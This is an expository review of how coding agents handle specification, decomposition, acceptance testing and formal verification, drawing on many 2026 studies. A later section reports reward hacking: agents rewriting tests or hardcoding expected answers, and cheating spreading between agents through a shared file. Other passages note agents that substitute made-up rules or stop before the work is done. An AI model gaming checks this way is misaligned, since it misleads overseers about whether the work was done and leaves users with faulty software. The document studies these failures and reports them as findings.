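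Supporters of specification-first development can reply to Brooks that trial versions take little effort to build with agents, so people can build something, learn from it and revise the specification. Some of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed worked this way when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted. Others discovered what they had not yet decided by drafting with an agent. This is a good reply, but it means abandoning the idea that the specification is finished before building starts.

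The usual reply to Naur is to record the reasons for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues report that, in practice, most archived records are agent-written descriptions of what changed, without explaining why. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026), a summary of two meetings of researchers and practitioners, calls the resulting loss of understanding "cognitive debt". The software keeps working, but the organisation gradually loses the knowledge needed to change it.

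### Whether agents ask

Users' first requests are often incomplete. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 records of real users working with coding agents and found that in 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project itself, which suggests that many of the others had to come from a person. *RealSWE* (2026) suggests that users leave things out because they don't realise the information matters or are unclear about what they want. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such gaps can affect the whole architecture of a new project, while in an existing project they usually affect a local change.

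Early agents rarely asked about missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents shortened descriptions of 500 software problems and access to a simulated user who had the full versions. The models did not ask questions unless instructed to. When they were required to ask, success rose by up to 74% compared with working alone, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 89% of its performance with the full descriptions.

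Agents left to decide when to ask questions still did badly in 2026. *CONTRA* (2026) finds that methods relying on the model to decide often miss necessary questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 tasks, which an agent could resolve only by asking. Many became apparent only after work had begun. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 35% of these problems. Its success rate was 69% when it was given complete information and 9% when it had to ask for what was missing.

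The scoring explains part of that collapse, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that resolves each of four independent gaps 60% of the time will resolve all four only about 13% of the time. A real export with three of its four rules right might still be useful, or it might leak data, depending on which rule is missing.

Agents do much better when they have to clarify the request before starting. Li and colleagues turned the Upwork jobs into 100 tasks, each with an incomplete request and a simulated client. The agent could ask unlimited questions but then had to build the software without further help. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed every acceptance test on 67% of the tasks. Even after the client had fully explained a requirement, agents gave wrong answers about it in 3–6% of cases.

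Liu and colleagues tested a harder situation, in which the user doesn't know the requirement either. In their main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The records show that the timed-out payments have usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice. The agent could ask the owner questions, but it had to find the answer in the project. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 11% of such tasks at the first attempt, compared with 64% with complete instructions. Its success rate rose to 30% after complaints about up to three failed deliveries.

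| Study | Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 9% | 69% |
| Liu and colleagues, first attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 11% | 64% |

Within each row, complete requirements helped a great deal, but the rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks differ and Trinh and colleagues allowed three attempts. The newest models may ask better questions, but someone still has to be able to answer them. The simulated client on the Upwork tasks had a complete and unchanging list of requirements, which few real clients have.

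Liu and colleagues had three models write a plan in a separate stage before building, but this did not make any of them succeed more often. The agents tended to stop exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. In 25 of 100 failed runs that were audited, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up, which was the most common error. In another 21, the agent ran a check that displayed the violation but did not fix it.

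### When the agent writes the specification

Many developers now let an agent draft the specification too. In *SDAD*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) advocate specification-driven work under the slogan "The Spec is the Code". They want agents to draft requirements and point out ambiguities, while people sign off. Roychoudhury and colleagues likewise expect the defining human skill to be judging whether a generated specification captures what people intended.

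That judgment requires reading, and many people read only part of the draft. Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed supplied the intent and had agents write the text. Most of those who did not build such tools read only parts of specifications or had other agents check them. Practitioners who read everything typically worked where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single recorded author and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments, although people may have discussed the files elsewhere.

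Reading only part of a draft specification is reasonable if people read the parts that state intent, but it becomes dangerous when the same agent also writes the code and the tests. If the agent takes "customer" to mean anyone with a login, that interpretation can end up in the specification, the permission check and the test of the permission check, and all three will be consistent. The draft may be the last place where a person could easily spot the mistake, because there it is one line of ordinary language.

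Even a good specification doesn't stay accurate by itself. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish drift, where the agent departs from the specification while building, from decay, where the code changes later and the specification doesn't. An automatic check can show that a specification sets a session limit of 30 minutes and the program allows 60, but a person has to say which is right. Developers also commonly skip specifications for small changes and urgent fixes, though a one-line change to the permission rule may matter more than the rest of the export feature.

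### What a specifier can control

People make most of the planning decisions in interactive sessions, but a specifier can settle only the questions that someone has noticed. The specifier has good tools for these. The specification can list prohibitions, such as "no export may contain another company's invoices", as well as features. It can include an example file and require the agent to stop and ask before making any choice about access or personal data. The specifier can also have the agent list its assumptions, although the list will omit any that the agent mistakes for facts. Trinh and colleagues found that confident wrong beliefs of this kind were one of the main patterns of failure.

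Monperrus suggests finding unnoticed gaps in a specification by giving it to two engineers or two independent models and comparing how the resulting programs behave. If one program exports 412 invoices and the other 398, someone can check the 14 extra invoices, find that they are deleted records, and decide whether the export should include them. The method reveals a gap only where the programs differ, and two models with similar training may well make the same choice. If both let anyone with a login export everything, the files will match. The company may then discover that it needed a permission rule only when a customer reports that a temporary employee has left with five years of sales records.

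## Decomposition: dividing the work and choosing the design

Once the invoicing company has a rule about who may export financial records, someone has to decide where to put it in the program. It could go in the export feature or in a shared permission check that every feature calls. Customers won't notice the choice at release, but it matters months later, when an agent adds an export of client addresses and either calls the shared check or writes its own.

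This is a decision about decomposition, which includes both the overall design and the division into pieces. The specification covers what the company wants, and both designs satisfy it. Scheduling, which means deciding which agent works on which piece and when, is a separate matter. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how tools now handle much of it. Codex gives each agent running at the same time its own working copy of the code, and another coding tool, Cline, keeps tasks and their dependencies on a shared board.

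Scheduling can fail even when the division is sound. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent handed pieces of a program to worker agents. With minimal instructions, teams scored about six points lower when the lead could keep working while its workers ran than when it had to wait for them. The lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished. Telling it to collect every report before going on closed the gap.

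### How large a piece an agent can take

How finely to divide a project depends partly on how much an agent can do in one go. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

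In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

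Even if the 27-hour figure were exact, people could not rely on the agent for 27-hour tasks, because it would fail at half of them and nobody would know in advance which half. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warned that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to detect. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, a 27-hour horizon implies 98% success only on tasks of up to about 47 minutes. METR can't check such figures directly, because measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks of each length.

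The tasks are also tidier than most real work because they are self-contained and a program can score success. METR compares the people doing them to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about agents' work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from what counts as failure, since OpenAI's rates exclude any task in which a person intervened.

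Dividing up a project is hard to score automatically, so a time horizon measured on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to how well AI agents do it. In one of the tasks in METR's update that depend on judgment, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing software is different work, but it also involves choosing a structure whose faults may appear only in use.

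### One project in six pieces

Suppose a project would take a skilled person 54 hours, and the company gives it to an agent with a 27-hour horizon. If the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, about 2.5%, its chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 0.5 to the power of *t*/27. For the whole project, that is 0.5², or 25%.

Suppose someone cuts the project into six nine-hour pieces that succeed or fail independently. Each has a success rate of 0.5 to the power of 1/3, about 79%. The chance that all six succeed, as the project requires, is 0.79 to the power of 6, again about 25%, so dividing the work does not by itself improve the odds.

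The gain comes from checking the pieces. If a check catches 70% of failures and the agent redoes each rejected piece until it passes, each attempt has a 79.4% chance of being right and a 6.2% chance of being wrong but unnoticed. About 93% of the pieces that pass are therefore right, and the chance that all six are right is about 64%. If the agent gets only one retry per piece, that chance is 56%.

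The same check could instead run only at the end, with the entire project sent back if it fails. The table compares the two approaches, again with unlimited retries.

| Failures the check catches | Sound result, six checked pieces | Sound result, one check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 48% | 40% |
| 70% | 64% | 53% |
| 90% | 86% | 77% |

In this example, better checks matter more than smaller pieces. Division still helps, because after a rejection the agent has to redo nine hours' worth of work instead of 54. At a 70% catch rate, the agent does an average of 63 hours' worth of work if the program is divided into six pieces and 114 if it isn't. A reviewer may well also catch more in a small piece than in a finished program, which would widen the gap between the columns.

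The assumptions are optimistic in several ways. Retrying doesn't always help. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. If a piece is like the tasks it always fails, a person has to build it or divide it differently. The pieces also aren't independent, since an agent that takes "customer" to mean anyone with a login can repeat the mistake in all six. And the pieces must fit together. If the six pieces meet at five points and each connection fails 5% of the time even when both sides are right, the chance that the whole works drops from 64% to 49%.

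Splitting work into smaller pieces also stops helping at some point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the relation between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI. Across 228 tasks, the relation was almost flat between two and 30 minutes. Splitting a half-hour job into five-minute ones would therefore make each piece hardly any easier for the agent, while adding more connections that could fail.

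The largest uncertainty is the success rate on real work. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided in October. If each of the six pieces succeeded at that rate, the project would be sound only 7% of the time with the same checks and retries.

Some projects can't be divided this way. METR counts work as one long task only if it doesn't split trivially into independent pieces, and its typical example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Whoever divides such work has to find boundaries that aren't obvious.

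### Programs built by many agents

The best-known attempt to build a large program with a team of agents produced a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote it in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

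Before the agents started work, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, designed the scaffolding, tests, environment and feedback that let them share one body of code, as the weblog post *Link* (2026) summarises. He didn't direct them while they worked. The agents coordinated their own changes in the shared repository, according to InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). The C compiler they built still had limitations that Carlini couldn't fix, including that it couldn't compile code for 16-bit x86.

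The project was also unusually easy to specify and check. People agreed long ago on what a C compiler must do, and the agents could compare their output with that of GCC, an established compiler, whereas the invoicing company has no finished export feature to compare with.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how such teams fail. It compares a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to up to 20 subagents, each with its own conversation. The agents had to build whole programs or libraries, and hidden tests scored the results. In one of the two benchmarks, ProgramBench, agents could also run the original program and compare its behaviour with that of their own version.

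On randomly drawn tasks, teams of agents passed only about 1 to 5 percentage points more tests than single agents, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On some hard tasks the gain was much larger, but often for reasons that had little to do with dividing the work. When rebuilding a database tool called atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped after passing 47% of the hidden tests, while a team reached 77%. The single agent reached 75% when one added sentence told it to explore the original program thoroughly before writing code. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and subagents added two percentage points.

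The researchers then kept both setups working for many hours on three hard programs and told the main agent to give each subagent its own module, a separate part of the program. GPT-5.6 Sol's team finished about 16 points ahead of the single agent on delta, a viewer for differences between files, and 20 points behind on solar, a compiler for the language Solidity. At equal cost, the team still led on delta and trailed on solar. But a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents beat a single agent on solar, though the team cost $167 and the single agent $102.

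Many of the losses came from code that several parts of a program depended on. Typically, an agent added an error check at a point that every input passed through, and the check rejected valid input meant for another feature. Lyu and colleagues could identify the cause of 22 breaks in the team runs, and 15 were of this kind, as were 15 of 27 in the single-agent runs. On solar, the main agent added a rule that rejected a string followed by a line break, which occurs in every line that imports other code. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and none revealed the fault.

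In a separate trial, a team of agents built an interpreter for the language Lua. The main agent built the core and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a different subagent. Two of those libraries needed access to the core's call stack, the record of which functions are currently running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. That gap accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the single agent's version passed and the team's didn't. The team's program would have failed those 69 tests even if every subagent had built its own library correctly. The trial ran each setup only once, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

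Samway and colleagues' experiments suggest that extra agents are most useful for planning. On ProgramBench, teams that used workers only for planning matched teams that used them at every stage, at half the cost. Using more than about four workers to write code brought little further gain, because they split the program into more files for the lead to integrate. Cheaper models were useful as planners, but using them to write code lowered the team's score below that of a strong agent working alone.

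"Planning" here was mostly running the original program to find out what it did, which is closer to recovering a specification than to dividing work. On another benchmark, Commit0, agents started with the file layout and empty functions, and delegating the code writing helped most. More agents could usefully fill in the code once somebody had chosen the structure.

### Whether agents choose sound designs

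Agents can produce orderly code structures. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, teams wrote more files and shorter functions than single agents, and their code was closer in structure to the original projects. Single agents built on newer models divide their code more than older ones did, but still less than teams. The team's lead was largest on delta, where the single agent kept nearly everything in one file. This association between undivided code and a larger team lead comes from only a handful of runs. The instruction to divide the work by module accounts for part of it, but in a control run that instruction alone explained at most a quarter of the team's lead at four hours.

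However, the number of files is a poor measure of good design. Lyu and colleagues associate more files with a better result on delta, while Samway and colleagues associate them with extra integration work. The Lua interpreter had tidy modules but lacked a connection between them. Good design depends on placing boundaries where each piece needs to know little about the others.

File counts don't reveal duplicated code either. If the invoicing program has five copies of the permission check, all five can pass their tests. When the rule changes, an agent may update four and leave the fifth, so the same customer data is protected in one export and exposed in another. A single shared check avoids this, but then one bad edit breaks all five exports, as happened on solar. Choosing between these risks requires guessing which features will change together.

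The benchmark experiments end when the program is finished, so they can't measure how its design will affect years of later changes. Some evidence suggests that agents' code is harder to build on. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which agents resolved fewer tasks when they started from code that other agents had written. Architecture may not be the cause, since bugs in the inherited code could have the same effect.

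The C compiler got a more positive review from Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. According to the summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Lattner was generally impressed with the code and concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation.

All of these programs had well-understood designs to follow. Textbooks describe a standard structure for compilers, and in ProgramBench agents must rebuild software that already exists. The evidence suggests that agents can now choose a workable structure for a familiar kind of program. There is much weaker evidence that they can do so for a new product whose requirements keep changing.

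The early adopters studied by Ververs and colleagues kept architectural decisions for themselves. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulates mixed teams under a similar rule, in which people approve changes to the architecture while agents tidy up code unsupervised. That rule is an assumption of the model, so the simulation can't show that human approval is necessary.

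### What the designer knows about the system

Suppose one manager asks an agent for an invoice export and receives a working feature. Another decides that the program will build the file in the background and email a link. The second manager has reason to ask whether the program should check permission when an employee requests the file, when they open the link, or both. If it checks only at the request, an employee who requests the file and then loses access at noon can still open the link when it arrives at one o'clock. The first manager may not know that employees request the file and open it at different times.

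Someone who designs the pieces knows what each one relies on the others to do. This helps them choose useful tests, such as one that withdraws a user's access between the request and the download. It also helps them trace faults. If an accountant receives an empty file, the designer can check whether the query found any invoices before looking at the file writer. A person who assigned only the goal can report the empty file but must rely on an agent to explain it.

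Hilton (2026) argues in *From Stonemasons to Carpenters* that agents could help developers learn to design. Hilton compares developers to the carpenters who build wooden forms for concrete bridges, because developers create the tests, boundaries and guardrails within which agents generate code. Agents write the code almost immediately, so developers quickly see the effects of a design choice, which once took weeks or months to become apparent.

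Building designs to compare them works best when the differences are visible at once. A developer can compare two ways of building the export in an afternoon and learn which one can handle a million invoices. To learn which one will be easier to change after three tax reforms, the developer still has to wait for those reforms or rely on experience with similar systems.

Designing the pieces requires a person to consider what passes between the core and the libraries, which someone who asks only for "a Lua interpreter" never has to do. The designer could still overlook a missing connection like the one in the Lua interpreter. Someone who approves a division that an agent proposed is between these two cases, because they see the chosen boundaries but may not learn which alternatives the agent rejected or what would have to change to make one of them the better choice.

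## Acceptance testing: deciding whether the result is right

After the agents finish the export feature and every automated test passes, someone at the invoicing company still has to decide whether to accept it. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, most agent users wanted a person to define what counts as evidence that a change works.

Engineers divide this decision into verification, which checks that the software meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it is what users need. Suppose the specification asks for a file with one invoice per line, but the accountant's program needs one line for each item sold. A file with one invoice per line would pass verification but fail validation.

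Someone who opens the file in the accountant's spreadsheet program will notice the missing zeros within a minute. They won't find another company's invoices in it unless they think to set up a second customer. Nor can they see what happens with a million invoices by using a test account that has twelve. Automated tests can cover far more situations, but they only compare the program's output with expected results that a person or an agent wrote earlier.

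A project may also reject a working change because the code would be hard to maintain or breaks the project's conventions. Whether a change passes the tests, whether it is useful and whether it is acceptable to the project are therefore separate questions.

### Changes that pass the tests and still fall short

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its changes and judged none of them ready to merge.

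Four of those 15 had passed the tests, but one of them still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue.

That sample was tiny, and the reviewers weren't the people who decide what enters the two projects. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 agent-written changes for issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores agents with automated tests. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written what. The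 maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score.

Even with that allowance, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had bad style or ignored the project's standards, which is a matter for code review. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem in the issue, so the tests had missed real faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests decided what counted as success, and about eight minutes when maintainers did.

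The comparison is harder on agents than real work would be, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems and doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. But it also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

Newer models do much better against maintainers' standards. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write merge criteria for tasks from their own projects. Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150.

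One of those tasks asked for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the same output. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

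Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on a harder set of tasks. Failed changes score zero and accepted ones can lose points for style, so at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts must have met every requirement for acceptance. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in a second place that the request didn't mention. Cognition is a vendor reporting results on its own benchmark, although Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also publishes scores from an earlier version.

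Human acceptance isn't a perfect standard either. While auditing the tasks, one of Cognition's agents found a security vulnerability in a project's existing code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

METR (2026) found a similar mix of progress and misunderstanding when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no earlier public model had, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to pursue. Better models thus leave fewer changes to reject, but a larger share of the remaining errors come from misunderstanding what the user meant.

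### When the same agent writes the tests

Each test needs an input and an expected result. The expected result is harder to produce, because it has to come from what the program should do. If an agent works out the expected result by reading the program, the test will confirm whatever the program already does. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which generating tests from faulty code reduced the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%.

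The same problem can arise when the agent writes the tests first, since an agent that misreads "customer" can build the mistake into both the tests and the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two things built from one interpretation fail on the same inputs. It also describes a less obvious gap that arises when the agent builds everything correctly but tests only the behaviour it considered. The untested behaviour works at first, but no test will fail if a later change breaks it.

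Many agent-written tests also check very little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had a weak check of the result or no explicit check. A test without an explicit check can still reveal a crash, but it can't detect a wrong total. Banik classified most of the changes by the form of the code, so the figure doesn't directly measure how many faults the tests would miss.

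Running a new test on the old code is an easy safeguard. If a test for a bug fix also passes before the fix, it isn't testing the fix. Lu and colleagues include this check in their benchmark. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, suggests that the check would catch many such tests. Only one fix in nine included a performance test, and most of the tests that projects merged also passed on the unfixed code.

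Old tests also need attention. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) finds that changes made with agents are less likely than human ones to update or delete existing tests. If the company decides to leave cancelled invoices out of the export, an old test may still require them, and an agent that sees the test fail may put the invoices back.

A company can have a second agent do the testing, but this helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation of the task by reading its code, reasoning or tests. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes even if neither reads the other's work. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an outside specification, a second model can only check the code against itself.

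Some evidence suggests that shared mistakes become less common as models improve. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models' failures were less correlated, but its tasks were self-contained problems with one correct behaviour, which is the most favourable case. Better models can't remove a shared error that comes from the request itself, such as two agents misreading the same ambiguous sentence about dates in the same way.

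*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models wrote tests that were better at detecting faults when given a plain-language description of the intended behaviour, but that people still had to check the expected results. For the export, an accountant could do this by working out the correct file for three customers whose cases are difficult, without looking at the program.

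### How many wrong changes get through

Suppose agents submit 100 changes, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Suppose also that the tests pass 98% of the right changes and catch 60% of the wrong ones. On average, 78.4 right changes and eight wrong ones pass, so about 9% of the 86.4 changes the company accepts are wrong.

If the tests share some of the agent's mistakes and catch only 30% of the wrong changes, 14 wrong ones pass, so about 15% of the accepted changes are wrong (14 out of 92.4). The weaker tests look like an improvement to the company because more changes pass.

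The table shows the share of accepted changes that are wrong for different agents and tests.

| Changes that are right before testing | Tests catch 30% of wrong ones | Tests catch 60% | Tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 32% | 21% | 6% |
| 80 of 100 | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 95 of 100 | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |

An agent that is right 95% of the time produces fewer accepted faults with weak tests than one that is right 80% of the time does with fairly good tests. Better models can therefore reduce the error rate even if nobody improves the tests. The number of faults may still rise if the company accepts many more changes. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 accepted changes contain about 20 wrong ones, compared with eight in the first example.

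A second set of tests that also catches 60% would cut the share of wrong changes in that example from 9% to 4%, provided its misses were unrelated to those of the first set. If it missed the same faults, the share would stay at 9%. Similarly, a person who tries out each accepted change and catches half of the remaining faults would cut the share to about 5%, but someone who repeats the cases the tests already cover may find nothing.

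Actual error rates can be higher than in the first example. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of a mid-sized model, Qwen3.6-27B, at the moment the agent's own check first passed. In about half of them, the agent had run the test file or module that also held the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of its changes in those runs failed the hidden tests. A stronger model would presumably do better, but the result shows that an agent can test in the right place and still stop too early.

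### Passing the tests without doing the task

Besides making mistakes, agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by rewriting the test or by having the program return the exact answer it expects. This is called reward hacking, and it can greatly inflate a model's measured ability. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR considers the higher figure to be outside the range its test can reliably measure.

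Cheating can also spread between agents that share work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or report the faulty test.

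When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that listed teammates' earlier submissions and marked each one accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, and results varied widely between models. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

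Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. That is far below 94%, but several times the rate among agents working alone. In another experiment, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

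Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, since they often cited it in their written reasoning. The cheat also shows a method that works, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats too. If the second explanation is right, a team should keep rejected cheats out of the material that other agents read.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But once a cheat was marked as accepted in the shared file, 82% still cheated after a warning. Warnings therefore work better before that happens, and a person who discovers the faulty test a day later may find that many agents have already copied the cheat.

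Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The evidence on whether cheating carries over to new problems is mixed. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. This difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

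In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and the faulty test was impossible to pass honestly. The results therefore show how cheating spreads once it has started, but not how often it starts in real projects. Faulty tests do occur in real projects, though, and the person doing acceptance testing should want to read an agent's report of one. Rejecting one agent's change leaves the next agent with the same reason to cheat until someone repairs the test.

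### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Formal verification replaces a sample of test cases with a mathematical proof. Somebody writes the specification in a formal language, in which every statement has one exact meaning. A rule for the export might be that every invoice in a customer's file belongs to that customer. An agent then writes the program and a proof that the program obeys the rule. A small program called a proof kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

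The proof checker rejects a wrong proof, however persuasive, so nobody has to trust the agent. A proof that passes covers every input the specification allows. The guarantee still depends on the checker's kernel being correct, an accurate mathematical description of the programming language, and a compiler that translates the program faithfully.

In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) argues for organising software work around such proofs. Agents can produce 5,000 lines of code faster than a person can check them, but a person can read a 25-line specification carefully. As in spec-as-source development, agents would regenerate the code whenever the specification changed, but they would also supply a proof. People would review only the specifications and measurements of the running program. Hickey estimates that this could reduce the attention people spend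 on review by more than 90%, but has not yet measured the reduction.

Roychoudhury and colleagues describe the same shift. Participants in their two meetings observed that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little scrutiny, so manual review is an unreliable safeguard. Language models have largely automated the search for proofs, and getting the right specification is now the harder problem.

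Requiring an agent to specify and verify its own code may add a modest cost. Hickey cites a trial on five components of systems software in which an agent required to do this cost at most 2.9 times as much as one that wasn't, and less than 1.4 times as much on three of the components. The trial used one model and three runs per condition. It measured cost rather than how often agents succeed, so it doesn't show how much of an ordinary business application they could verify.

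The short specification is hard to get right. A program that always produces an empty file obeys the export rule, because an empty file contains nobody else's invoices. A second rule, that every invoice in the customer's records must appear in the file, excludes the empty file. But it also requires the program to export deleted invoices that the database hides rather than erases, so the proof would guarantee that the program always makes this mistake.

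Automatic checks can find some bad specifications. Hickey proposes inserting bugs into the program and confirming that the proof fails each time. This would show that the first export rule is too weak, since a version that drops half the invoices still obeys it. Another check requires an example that satisfies all the conditions, which catches specifications whose conditions contradict each other. Neither check would catch the specification in the deleted-invoices case, because it is complete and consistent but describes the wrong behavior.

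Hickey also wants a separate agent to derive examples from the original request and compare them with the specification. But agents can misread a request in the same way. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of machine-written specifications that were both wrong. The two had the same wrong meaning in about 25% of pairs on one benchmark and about 10% on another. Writing them in different formal languages reduced these rates to 22% and 6%. Comparing specifications exposes many errors, but a person who knows what happens to deleted invoices has to catch the rest. That person must be able to read the formal rule. Hickey has designed an experiment to test whether one style of formal language makes specifications easier for people to read, but treats the answer as open.

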